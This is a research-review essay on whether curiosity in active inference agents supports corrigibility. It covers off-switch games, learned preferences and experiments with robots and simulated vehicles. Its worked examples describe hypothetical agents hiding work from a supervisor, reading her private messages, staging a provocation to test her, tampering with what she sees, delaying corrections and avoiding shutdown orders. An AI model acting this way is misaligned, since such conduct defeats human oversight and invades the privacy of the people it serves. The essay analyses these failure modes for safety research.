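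Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module simple enough for programmers to verify. The module should override the rest of the system, which should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible within CIRL. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It specifies a small set of utilities and proves them sufficient for corrigibility in a one-round version of the off-switch game. Under one of its definitions, the switch still works if an order to turn off would in fact turn the agent off. In an active inference agent, such a utility would have to take priority over the score. If it were just another preference within the score, enough information could outweigh it.

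### Correcting beliefs and correcting preferences

The claim that active inference agents correct themselves is plausible for beliefs about the world, which observations can change and curiosity leads the agent to test. The standard score has no corresponding process for preferences. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Daniel Filan described the usual distinction, that beliefs should change when they do not match the world, whereas desires lead us to change the world. Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, said that the original active inference literature handles this distinction with "fixed priors", which are expectations that never update. For example, a person who gets cold finds a jacket instead of coming to accept a lower body temperature.

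A fixed preference is useful for staying warm, but it is a problem if the designer chose the wrong one. Suppose the designer of the agent at the valve typed 0.5 for the harm penalty instead of 5. The agent would open the valve without asking. After an accident, it would know the valve had been unsafe and might revise its estimate of how often valves are, but its harm penalty would still be 0.5. If the supervisor then shouted at it, the agent would learn something about when supervisors shout and could use that to avoid her.

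To make the preferences correctable, the designer has to make the agent uncertain about them. One way is to replace the fixed distribution C(o) with C(o|θ), where the hidden state θ represents what the person wants, and to average over the agent's belief about θ. Suppose the agent thinks the right penalty for harm is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. This uncertainty has no effect on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves as if it were certain of the average, which here is 2.75.

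The agent also needs a model of how feedback depends on θ. If it expects the supervisor to object 90% of the time when the right penalty is 5 and 10% of the time when it is 0.5, an objection raises its estimate from 2.75 to 4.55. If it thinks she objects half the time whatever the right penalty is, the same objection changes nothing. If the right penalty is 50, no amount of feedback will raise the estimate above 5, because the designer didn't include 50 among the possible values.

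With these additions, curiosity about θ gives the agent a reason to ask people what they want, which is an advantage over an agent with fixed preferences. But the designer has to specify the possible preferences and how they relate to people's behaviour, and a mistake in either could leave the agent confident in the wrong answer.

### Preferences learned from experience

Active inference researchers have studied agents that learn their own preferences, usually without human feedback. In another experiment in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, the agent on the frozen lake started with no preferences, counted the outcomes it encountered, and came to prefer the frequent ones. If it starts with one count each for the hole and the goal and then falls into the hole three times, the counts are 4 and 1, and it prefers the hole to the goal by ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

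Some simulated agents came to prefer the hole because they happened to fall into it first and could not get out. Others found the goal, a frisbee, and came to prefer that. When the agents learned about the lake and their preferences at the same time, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. The paper counts such agents as successful because they settled into consistent behaviour. It also says that developing such "ulterior motives" would clearly be undesirable in an agent meant to pursue a reward chosen in advance.

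In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to agents that use neural networks. They trained each agent's model of the world, then kept it fixed while the agent updated its preferences after every episode. On a larger frozen lake that never changed, agents that learned preferences over states settled into a small area and grew more confident that they preferred it. They explored the most when the map changed every 20 steps, but went back to repeating familiar routes when it changed at every step.

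In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls. Those that started next to a wall did not move. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the agents built up counts for walls. They say that designers who use the method give up control over the agent's preferences, and that the method would be inappropriate for applications such as autonomous vehicles unless people supervised the learning of precise preferences.

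These agents therefore correct their preferences only by matching them to what usually happens. An agent that often caused accidents could come to prefer accidents. This matters for the proposal to derive obedience from a preference against harm, because Da Costa and colleagues expect the agent to learn its other preferences from experience. They cite closely related work by Sajid and Tigas. Da Costa and colleagues intend the preference against harm to guide this learning, but the experiments did not test whether it would.

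To learn the right thing, the agent would have to count what people approve of instead of what it encounters, and allow for the fact that people may approve without knowing what happened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites earlier work in which agents that wanted to help people still had incentives to tamper with what those people could see. An agent that treated approval as its preference, rather than as evidence about θ, would have a stronger incentive to tamper, because a supervisor who never saw the damage would keep approving.

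### Whether minimising surprise favours correction

Wen makes a more direct claim, that an active inference agent's drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback". The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave it. Suppose an agent expects its supervisor to correct 10% of its work, and she corrects half. A correction carries 2.30 nats of surprise and the absence of one 0.11, for an average of 1.20. The agent has several ways to reduce this:

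| Response | Average surprise (nats) |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1.20 |
| Expect corrections half the time | 0.69 |
| Improve the work until she corrects only 10% of it | 0.33 |
| Hide the work so that she never corrects it, and expect no corrections | 0 |

Wen is thinking of an agent that improves its work, but hiding the work reduces surprise further. Kulveit similarly says that an active inference system without preferences would by default try to make its environment more predictable. A person who may intervene at any time makes the environment less predictable.

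The claim becomes more plausible if the agent has a strong preference for obeying corrections. If its preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to obeying an order and 0.01 to ignoring one, ignoring an order scores 4.6 nats worse. But the agent would then obey because of this preference rather than its curiosity, and the preference would not stop it from arranging to receive fewer orders, as Carey's faulty agent did when it avoided the shutdown command.

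Wen's design could also make agents easier to correct. Higher agents pass preferences down with a precision that determines whether a lower agent treats them as firm commands or has some freedom to depart from them. A person at the top could therefore change an agent's preferences directly, without having to persuade it that its existing ones were wrong. However, Wen expects agents to protect their stability by updating cautiously. In his example, an agent whose colour model has a 12% error recommends gradual changes to preserve its accuracy with shapes. This caution may be sensible engineering, but it could also lead an agent to delay a correction that people wanted immediately.

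Curiosity gives the agent a better reason to listen to its supervisor than minimizing surprise does, because her corrections are informative as long as the agent cannot predict them. But curiosity gives the agent no reason to comply, since it gains the information by hearing the correction, whether or not it then does what she said.

### Asking, watching and provoking

An agent can learn what people want by asking them, by watching them without telling them, or by doing something to see how they react. Da Costa and colleagues expect a curious agent to ask questions, but the curiosity term rewards whichever method yields the most information.

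Suppose the agent wants to know whether the supervisor cares about a certain kind of damage, and thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't. Asking her yields 0.37 nats of information if her answer is right 90% of the time, or 0.27 after a penalty of 0.1 for interrupting. If her private messages would reveal the answer with 86% reliability, reading them yields 0.29 nats with no penalty, so the agent reads them. The penalty, which the designer may have meant as a courtesy to the supervisor, makes spying on her more attractive than asking.

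An agent can learn only so much by watching people, because the same behaviour can fit different goals. If the supervisor would keep the valve shut whether she feared the damage or had no use for the steam, watching her keep it shut doesn't help the agent tell which is true. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a more general version of this. Suppose that keeping the valve shut is her only good option if she fears the damage, and one of two equally good options if she doesn't. Seeing her keep it shut then raises the agent's probability that she fears the damage from 50% to only 67%, however rational she is. The paper proposes that people choose actions partly to teach the agent what they want, and that the agent interpret them accordingly, but a person has no reason to teach the agent if she doesn't know it is watching.

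When watching doesn't settle the question, an agent can create a situation in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. In a harmless example from Kulveit, someone who could see the world only through hundreds of security cameras would struggle to tell which figure on the screens was them, and could find out fastest by waving. The agent at the valve could start to open it and see whether the supervisor ran to stop it. If her reaction revealed what she cared about with 99% reliability, the provocation would yield 0.64 nats of information, so the agent would choose it over asking unless its penalty was more than 0.27 higher than the penalty for asking.

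A designer can penalize spying and provocation, but would have to think of each method in advance. An agent that treated people's wishes as uncertain could work out some of these limits itself, since most people would object to someone reading their messages or staging an emergency to test them. But it would have to weigh that objection before gathering the information, when it was still unsure what they wanted and had the most to learn.

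## What the curiosity term becomes when agents are built

The agent at the valve has so few states that its curiosity term takes one line of arithmetic to compute. A robot that learns from a camera has far too many states for that, so its designers compute a simpler quantity and hope it has the same effect. They also choose how much weight to give it. Whether they may set that weight to zero depends on where the curiosity term comes from.

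### Derived or chosen

The usual argument for the term starts from perception. In active inference, an agent revises its beliefs by minimising the variational free energy, which for an observation o and a belief q(s) is

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[ln p(o|s)]

Here p(s) is the belief the agent held before the observation. The first term, the complexity, measures how far the belief has moved. The average in the second term is the accuracy, which measures how well the new belief explains the observation. F is never lower than the surprise of the observation. Proponents argue that an agent that minimises free energy when it perceives must also expect its future actions to minimise it, and that this leads to expected free energy.

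Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, found that the signs do not match. Moving a belief counts as a cost in F, but as a benefit in expected free energy. They carried F into the future without changing its terms, called the result the free energy of the future (FEF), and compared it with expected free energy:

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

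The function p̃ is a model of the world biased towards what the agent prefers. FEF contains the agent's belief after the observation, while G contains its belief before it. This makes G equal to FEF minus the information gain, so the curiosity term is there "by construction". Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent that minimised FEF would explore as little as possible.

That conclusion depends on how the preferences enter p̃. Millidge and colleagues obtain the curiosity term in G by multiplying the preferred probability of each observation by the belief the agent would hold after seeing it. With the same p̃ and correct updating, FEF reduces to the expected cost alone, and the agent is merely indifferent to information. FEF penalizes information if the designer instead builds the preferences into the probability of each observation in each state.

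Their own proposal, the free energy of the expected future, measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants. It keeps the information gain but drops the penalty for ambiguity, which leaves only the risk term. At the valve, the choice of formula changes what the agent does:

| Action | Expected cost only | Cost plus information | Expected free energy | Risk only |
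|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 2.5 | 3.19 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Ask the supervisor | 0.1 | 0.47 | −0.27 | −0.59 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent waits under either reading of FEF (the first two columns of scores), but asks under expected free energy or risk alone. The risk-only score favours asking most strongly, but partly for a bad reason. Without the ambiguity penalty, the supervisor's errors count in her favour. An agent that uses this score and has no preference among pictures would favour a screen of 100 random pixels over a blank one by 69.3 nats, whereas expected free energy ranks the two equally. Millidge and colleagues consider the risk-only score better grounded and suggest it as a "plug-in replacement". A designer who prioritised theoretical justification could therefore build an agent that is distracted by noise.

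In the master's thesis *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Schneider (2021) questions an earlier step, in which researchers get information gain out of G by replacing the belief the preference-biased model would form after an observation with the belief the agent would actually form. The two beliefs can be very different. Suppose the biased model gives a 1% chance that a valve is unsafe, the agent gives a 50% chance, and a supervisor who is right 90% of the time says "unsafe". The chance then rises to 8% under the biased model and 90% for the agent.

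Schneider shows that, for commonly used distributions, the replacement is exact only if the policy already produces the preferred states. Without the replacement, the score becomes risk over states plus ambiguity. This is the formula from Da Costa and colleagues, under which the agent at the valve waits. In a small test environment, only the agents that made the replacement sought information.

One can avoid the replacement by defining expected free energy differently at the outset. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, compares two definitions. If expected free energy is defined as risk over observations plus ambiguity, the information-gain form follows exactly, but nobody has yet derived that definition from first principles. The other definition, risk over states plus ambiguity, has a derivation but does not lead to the information-gain form.

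The two definitions agree when observations reveal the state without noise. Champion and colleagues note that later work by Friston and others connects variational and expected free energy under roughly this condition. This is awkward for the justification, because when an agent sees the state exactly, the curiosity term also rewards it for tossing a coin forever.

Champion and colleagues also found a limit on preferences that matters for safety. Suppose a designer specifies preferences over both states and observations in the same model, and the agent's sensor is right 90% of the time. Even if the preferred probability that the valve is safe is 1, the preferred probability of an "unsafe" reading is 0.1. It cannot go any lower, so the strongest possible aversion to that reading is ln 9, or 2.2 nats, less than half the penalty of 5 for harm. This limit does not apply if the designer specifies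 preferences over observations alone.

Defenders of the term can cite a proof by De Vries and colleagues that planning by expected free energy is a case of minimising variational free energy, provided the designer adds "epistemic priors" to the model. These are extra factors that make informative actions more probable from the start. The theorem is useful because it lets a designer use one method for perception and planning. But the designer still chooses to add curiosity, through priors in the model instead of a term in the objective.

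*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that learn their own models. Two of its priors each reward information about how states produce observations, while information about how states change has no matching ambiguity term. The paper explains why this is not double counting, but the agent's relative curiosity about different things still follows from the priors its designer added.

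A designer can therefore reduce or drop the curiosity term without contradicting the account of perception that active inference starts from. This weakens the VERSES white paper's claim that curiosity comes with intelligence, as far as that claim rests on free energy. It also makes Byrnes's advice to switch curiosity off easier to follow, since the remaining agent is well defined and minimises expected cost. But defenders of curiosity cannot rely on the theory to guarantee that an agent will ask before acting, since it does not require the agent to be curious.

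None of these critics thinks curiosity is useless. Schneider's simulated robots used it to solve manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, where methods without directed exploration failed.

### Models in which curiosity guides nothing

A designer can also keep the term and find that it has no effect. In many engineering models, the state changes linearly, each action adds a push to it, and all the noise follows bell curves of fixed width. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that agents with such models have no reason to explore, a result that Corva reports and builds on. For one quantity and one sensor, the information gain is

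½ ln(1 + Σ/R)

where Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. An action changes the value the agent predicts, but that value does not appear in the formula. This is why the curiosity term cancelled for the agent on a line whose sensor was equally noisy everywhere, and it cancels however far ahead such an agent plans.

Control engineers studied the same question about fifty years earlier under the name of dual control. They asked when a controller should disturb a system to learn about it. If no action can change how accurately the controller will know the state, it has no reason to disturb the system to learn more and can treat its best estimate as the truth.

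Corva's theorem shows that curiosity returns under only two conditions. The noise has to vary with the state, and the agent has to be able to reach states where the noise differs. With a single sensor, these conditions are enough to make some actions more informative than others. Corva's everyday example is walking closer to read a sign.

With several sensors, the differences can cancel out. In one of Corva's examples, two sensors have noise variances of 1 and 2 at one location and 2 and 1 at another. The agent would learn more about one quantity at the first location and more about the other at the second. The curiosity term is 0.55 nats at both, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either location, even if only one of the quantities matters for safety.

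The theorem applies to an agent that updates its beliefs with a common approximation, which uses the noise level at the predicted state. Corva leaves open whether exact updating would have the same effect. The agent also knows how its world works, so the result concerns information about the current state, not novelty.

These results make some safety tests uninformative. If engineers tested an agent on a linear model with fixed noise, it would behave identically at every curiosity weight and might look safe. The same agent could behave differently with a camera that is more accurate at close range, because it would have a reason to approach whatever it was uncertain about, including people.

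### Stand-ins for information gain

To compute the curiosity term exactly, an agent would have to work out what it would believe after every observation an action might produce. This is rarely possible when the belief is about thousands or millions of neural network parameters, so builders use stand-ins.

In practice, the curiosity term is often a measure of disagreement. The builder trains several models, or several output heads on one model, and scores an action by how much their predictions differ. The idea is that the predictions will agree where the models have had plenty of data and differ where they have not.

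An agent that seeks out disagreement between its models can end up observing the wrong things. Suppose a plant has a noisy gauge, whose readings have a standard deviation of 10, and a precise gauge with a standard deviation of 1. Each model has estimated the gauges' averages from its own readings, 100 from the noisy gauge and four from the precise one. The variance between the models' estimates is about 1 for the noisy gauge and 0.25 for the precise one, so the agent would read the noisy gauge again. But the exact information gain from one more reading after n readings is ½ ln(1 + 1/n), which is 0.005 nats for the noisy gauge and 0.11 for the precise one. An agent using the exact term would therefore read the precise gauge, where the expected gain is about 22 times as large.

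Disagreement can also be low when the models are all wrong. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues found this in a simulated car (*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, 2026). They trained a driving model on 96,000 frames from an expert driver. The car planned by predicting 12 to 15 steps ahead, and each plan's score included a small reward for disagreement among five heads that predicted the next state.

Kwon and colleagues then tested whether the car's internal states still carried information about obstacles. They measured how often a scene with an obstacle got a higher reading than a scene without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector applied to the car's internal state scored 0.85 just after the car had observed the road. On states the car predicted, it scored 0.79 one step ahead and 0.71 fifteen steps ahead. Disagreement among the five heads scored 0.52 and 0.51, because the heads'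 predictions all lost the obstacles in the same way and so still agreed.

The car therefore had no curiosity about the thing most likely to damage it. This is the failure of the agent that is certain its supervisors are right 90% of the time, except that here nobody wrote the false certainty into the model. It arose in training. (The detector had learned from states based on real observations, so part of its decline may come from applying it to imagined ones.)

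When several heads learn from the same targets, their disagreement can vanish altogether. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, measured it at around 0.0000001 in their agent and used a count of visits to do the work instead. Leaving aside a scaling factor, their bonus is

tanh²(1/√(N + 1))

where N is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given kind of situation. The bonus starts at 0.58 and falls to 0.09 after ten tries and 0.01 after a hundred.

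A curiosity bonus based on counts fades reliably, but it does so whether or not the agent has learned anything, and the designer has to decide which situations to treat as the same. If the count for the valve ignored the pressure in the pipe, a hundred tries at low pressure would leave the agent with no curiosity about what happens at high pressure. If the count included the time of day to the second, nearly every situation would be treated as new.

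Estimation errors can also keep curiosity from fading. Schneider considers a robot whose preferences form a bell curve of width σ around a target, so that missing the target by a distance d carries a penalty of d²/(2σ²). The width then acts as the curiosity weight. For 0.37 nats of information, the robot would accept a miss of about 0.86σ, which is 0.86 cm if σ is 1 cm and 8.6 cm if σ is 10 cm. In theory the information runs out and the robot settles on the target, but Schneider points out that an estimate of the information is unlikely to reach exactly zero. If the estimate stayed at 0.05 nats, the robot would keep accepting misses of up to 0.32σ to collect information that did not exist.

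Agents built from language models, such as the untested ones Wen proposes, would also need a stand-in, because a model that writes its beliefs as sentences does not supply the probabilities the formula requires. One could ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers differ, but the answers would share any errors the model had learned, as the five heads in the car did.

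### Robots that learn by playing

The clearest experiment on what curiosity does for a learning robot measured only performance. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) simulated robots, each with two wheels, a jointed arm, a small camera and touch sensors. The robots had to obey commands made up of a verb, a colour and an object, such as "push red pillar left". They trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers then tested them on the other 120.

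The robots learned by reinforcement learning to minimise

G = −η KL(q(z|o) ‖ p(z)) − r − αH

where z is the neural network's internal summary of the situation, r is the reward for obeying the command, and H measures how random the robot's movements are. The first term is a stand-in for information gain. It measures how far the observation that actually arrived moved the network's belief, whereas the exact term averages over observations that might arrive. The designers set both weights, η and α, by hand, and standard expected free energy has no bonus for random movement.

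After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots with full curiosity succeeded on average at 85.1% of the commands they hadn't been trained on, against 41% for robots without curiosity. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity speeds up this kind of learning but isn't strictly necessary for it. These robots became capable without the curiosity drive that Byrnes thinks an untrained AI probably needs. However, the comparison removed only the curiosity terms, so the robots still had the bonus for random movement to make them try things.

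The arena contained nothing a robot could break and nobody it could hurt, so the experiment cannot show whether the curious robots were more careful. Partway through training, they often played with the objects without carrying out the command.

A simulated tutor spoke whenever a robot achieved any of the possible goals, including goals it had not been told to pursue. The best-performing robots were curious about the tutor's voice as well as about what they saw and touched. The curiosity term could therefore reward a robot for doing something other than what it was told, because doing so made the tutor speak. The speech in this case was useful teaching, but an agent that gained information from a supervisor's alarm would have the same kind of incentive.

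### Vehicles and crashes

Two experiments with simulated vehicles did measure safety, but neither compared agents with different amounts of curiosity.

The car that Kwon and colleagues built avoided all 28 obstacles it met in 11 drives when the software gave it their coordinates. When they removed the coordinates and five other mechanisms that helped it avoid obstacles, it avoided none. It collided in all three drives and covered only 44% of the route on average, though it kept closer to the centre of its lane. The reward for disagreement, which stood in for curiosity, had a weight of 0.1 throughout, while the obstacle penalty had a weight of 40 in the full system. The car's safety came from that penalty and the related mechanisms. The experiment used one trained model, three fixed routes and stationary obstacles, so it is better evidence that a stand-in for curiosity can fail to keep a car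 safe than of how often it will.

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used free energy to supervise vehicles rather than drive them. Each supervised vehicle had a "gatekeeper", a separate program that estimated the risk ahead and switched the vehicle between aggressive and defensive driving. The gatekeeper can evaluate the vehicle using preferences that the vehicle's own program cannot access, which should make those preferences harder to exploit.

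The simulated highway carried 24 vehicles, and up to 12 of them had gatekeepers. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures of ten steps each and averaged its risk estimate with those of its neighbours. It called for defensive driving when the average rose above a threshold and allowed aggressive driving again once the average had fallen well below that threshold. The researchers ran each arrangement 1,200 times, with up to 80 steps per run.

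With four gatekeepers, the fleet crashed slightly less often than when all 12 vehicles drove aggressively throughout. With 12 gatekeepers, crashes stayed close to the number for a fully defensive fleet during the first half of the run, then rose above it. For part of the run, the 12 gatekeepers also had a lower overall loss than either the aggressive or the defensive fleet. This loss combined speed, safe distances and collisions. Typically only 10% to 40% of the 12 gatekeepers were driving defensively at any one time.

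These safety results are real, but they aren't evidence for or against curiosity, because Walters and colleagues left out the information terms. The gatekeepers could see everything relevant on the simulated road, so they had no hidden state to learn about. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of risk was then identical to expected utility with later outcomes discounted. Any planner that simulated the same futures and weighed the same losses would have made the same decisions.

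For settings where information does matter, they propose rewarding or penalising it depending on the purpose, with a reward in research or corporate strategy and a penalty in safety-critical work, where people want to avoid unexpected behaviour. Such a penalty would raise the score for opening the valve from 2.5 to 3.19, as intended. But it would also raise the score for asking the supervisor from 0.1 to 0.47, so a gatekeeper that used it would discourage asking as well as experimenting.
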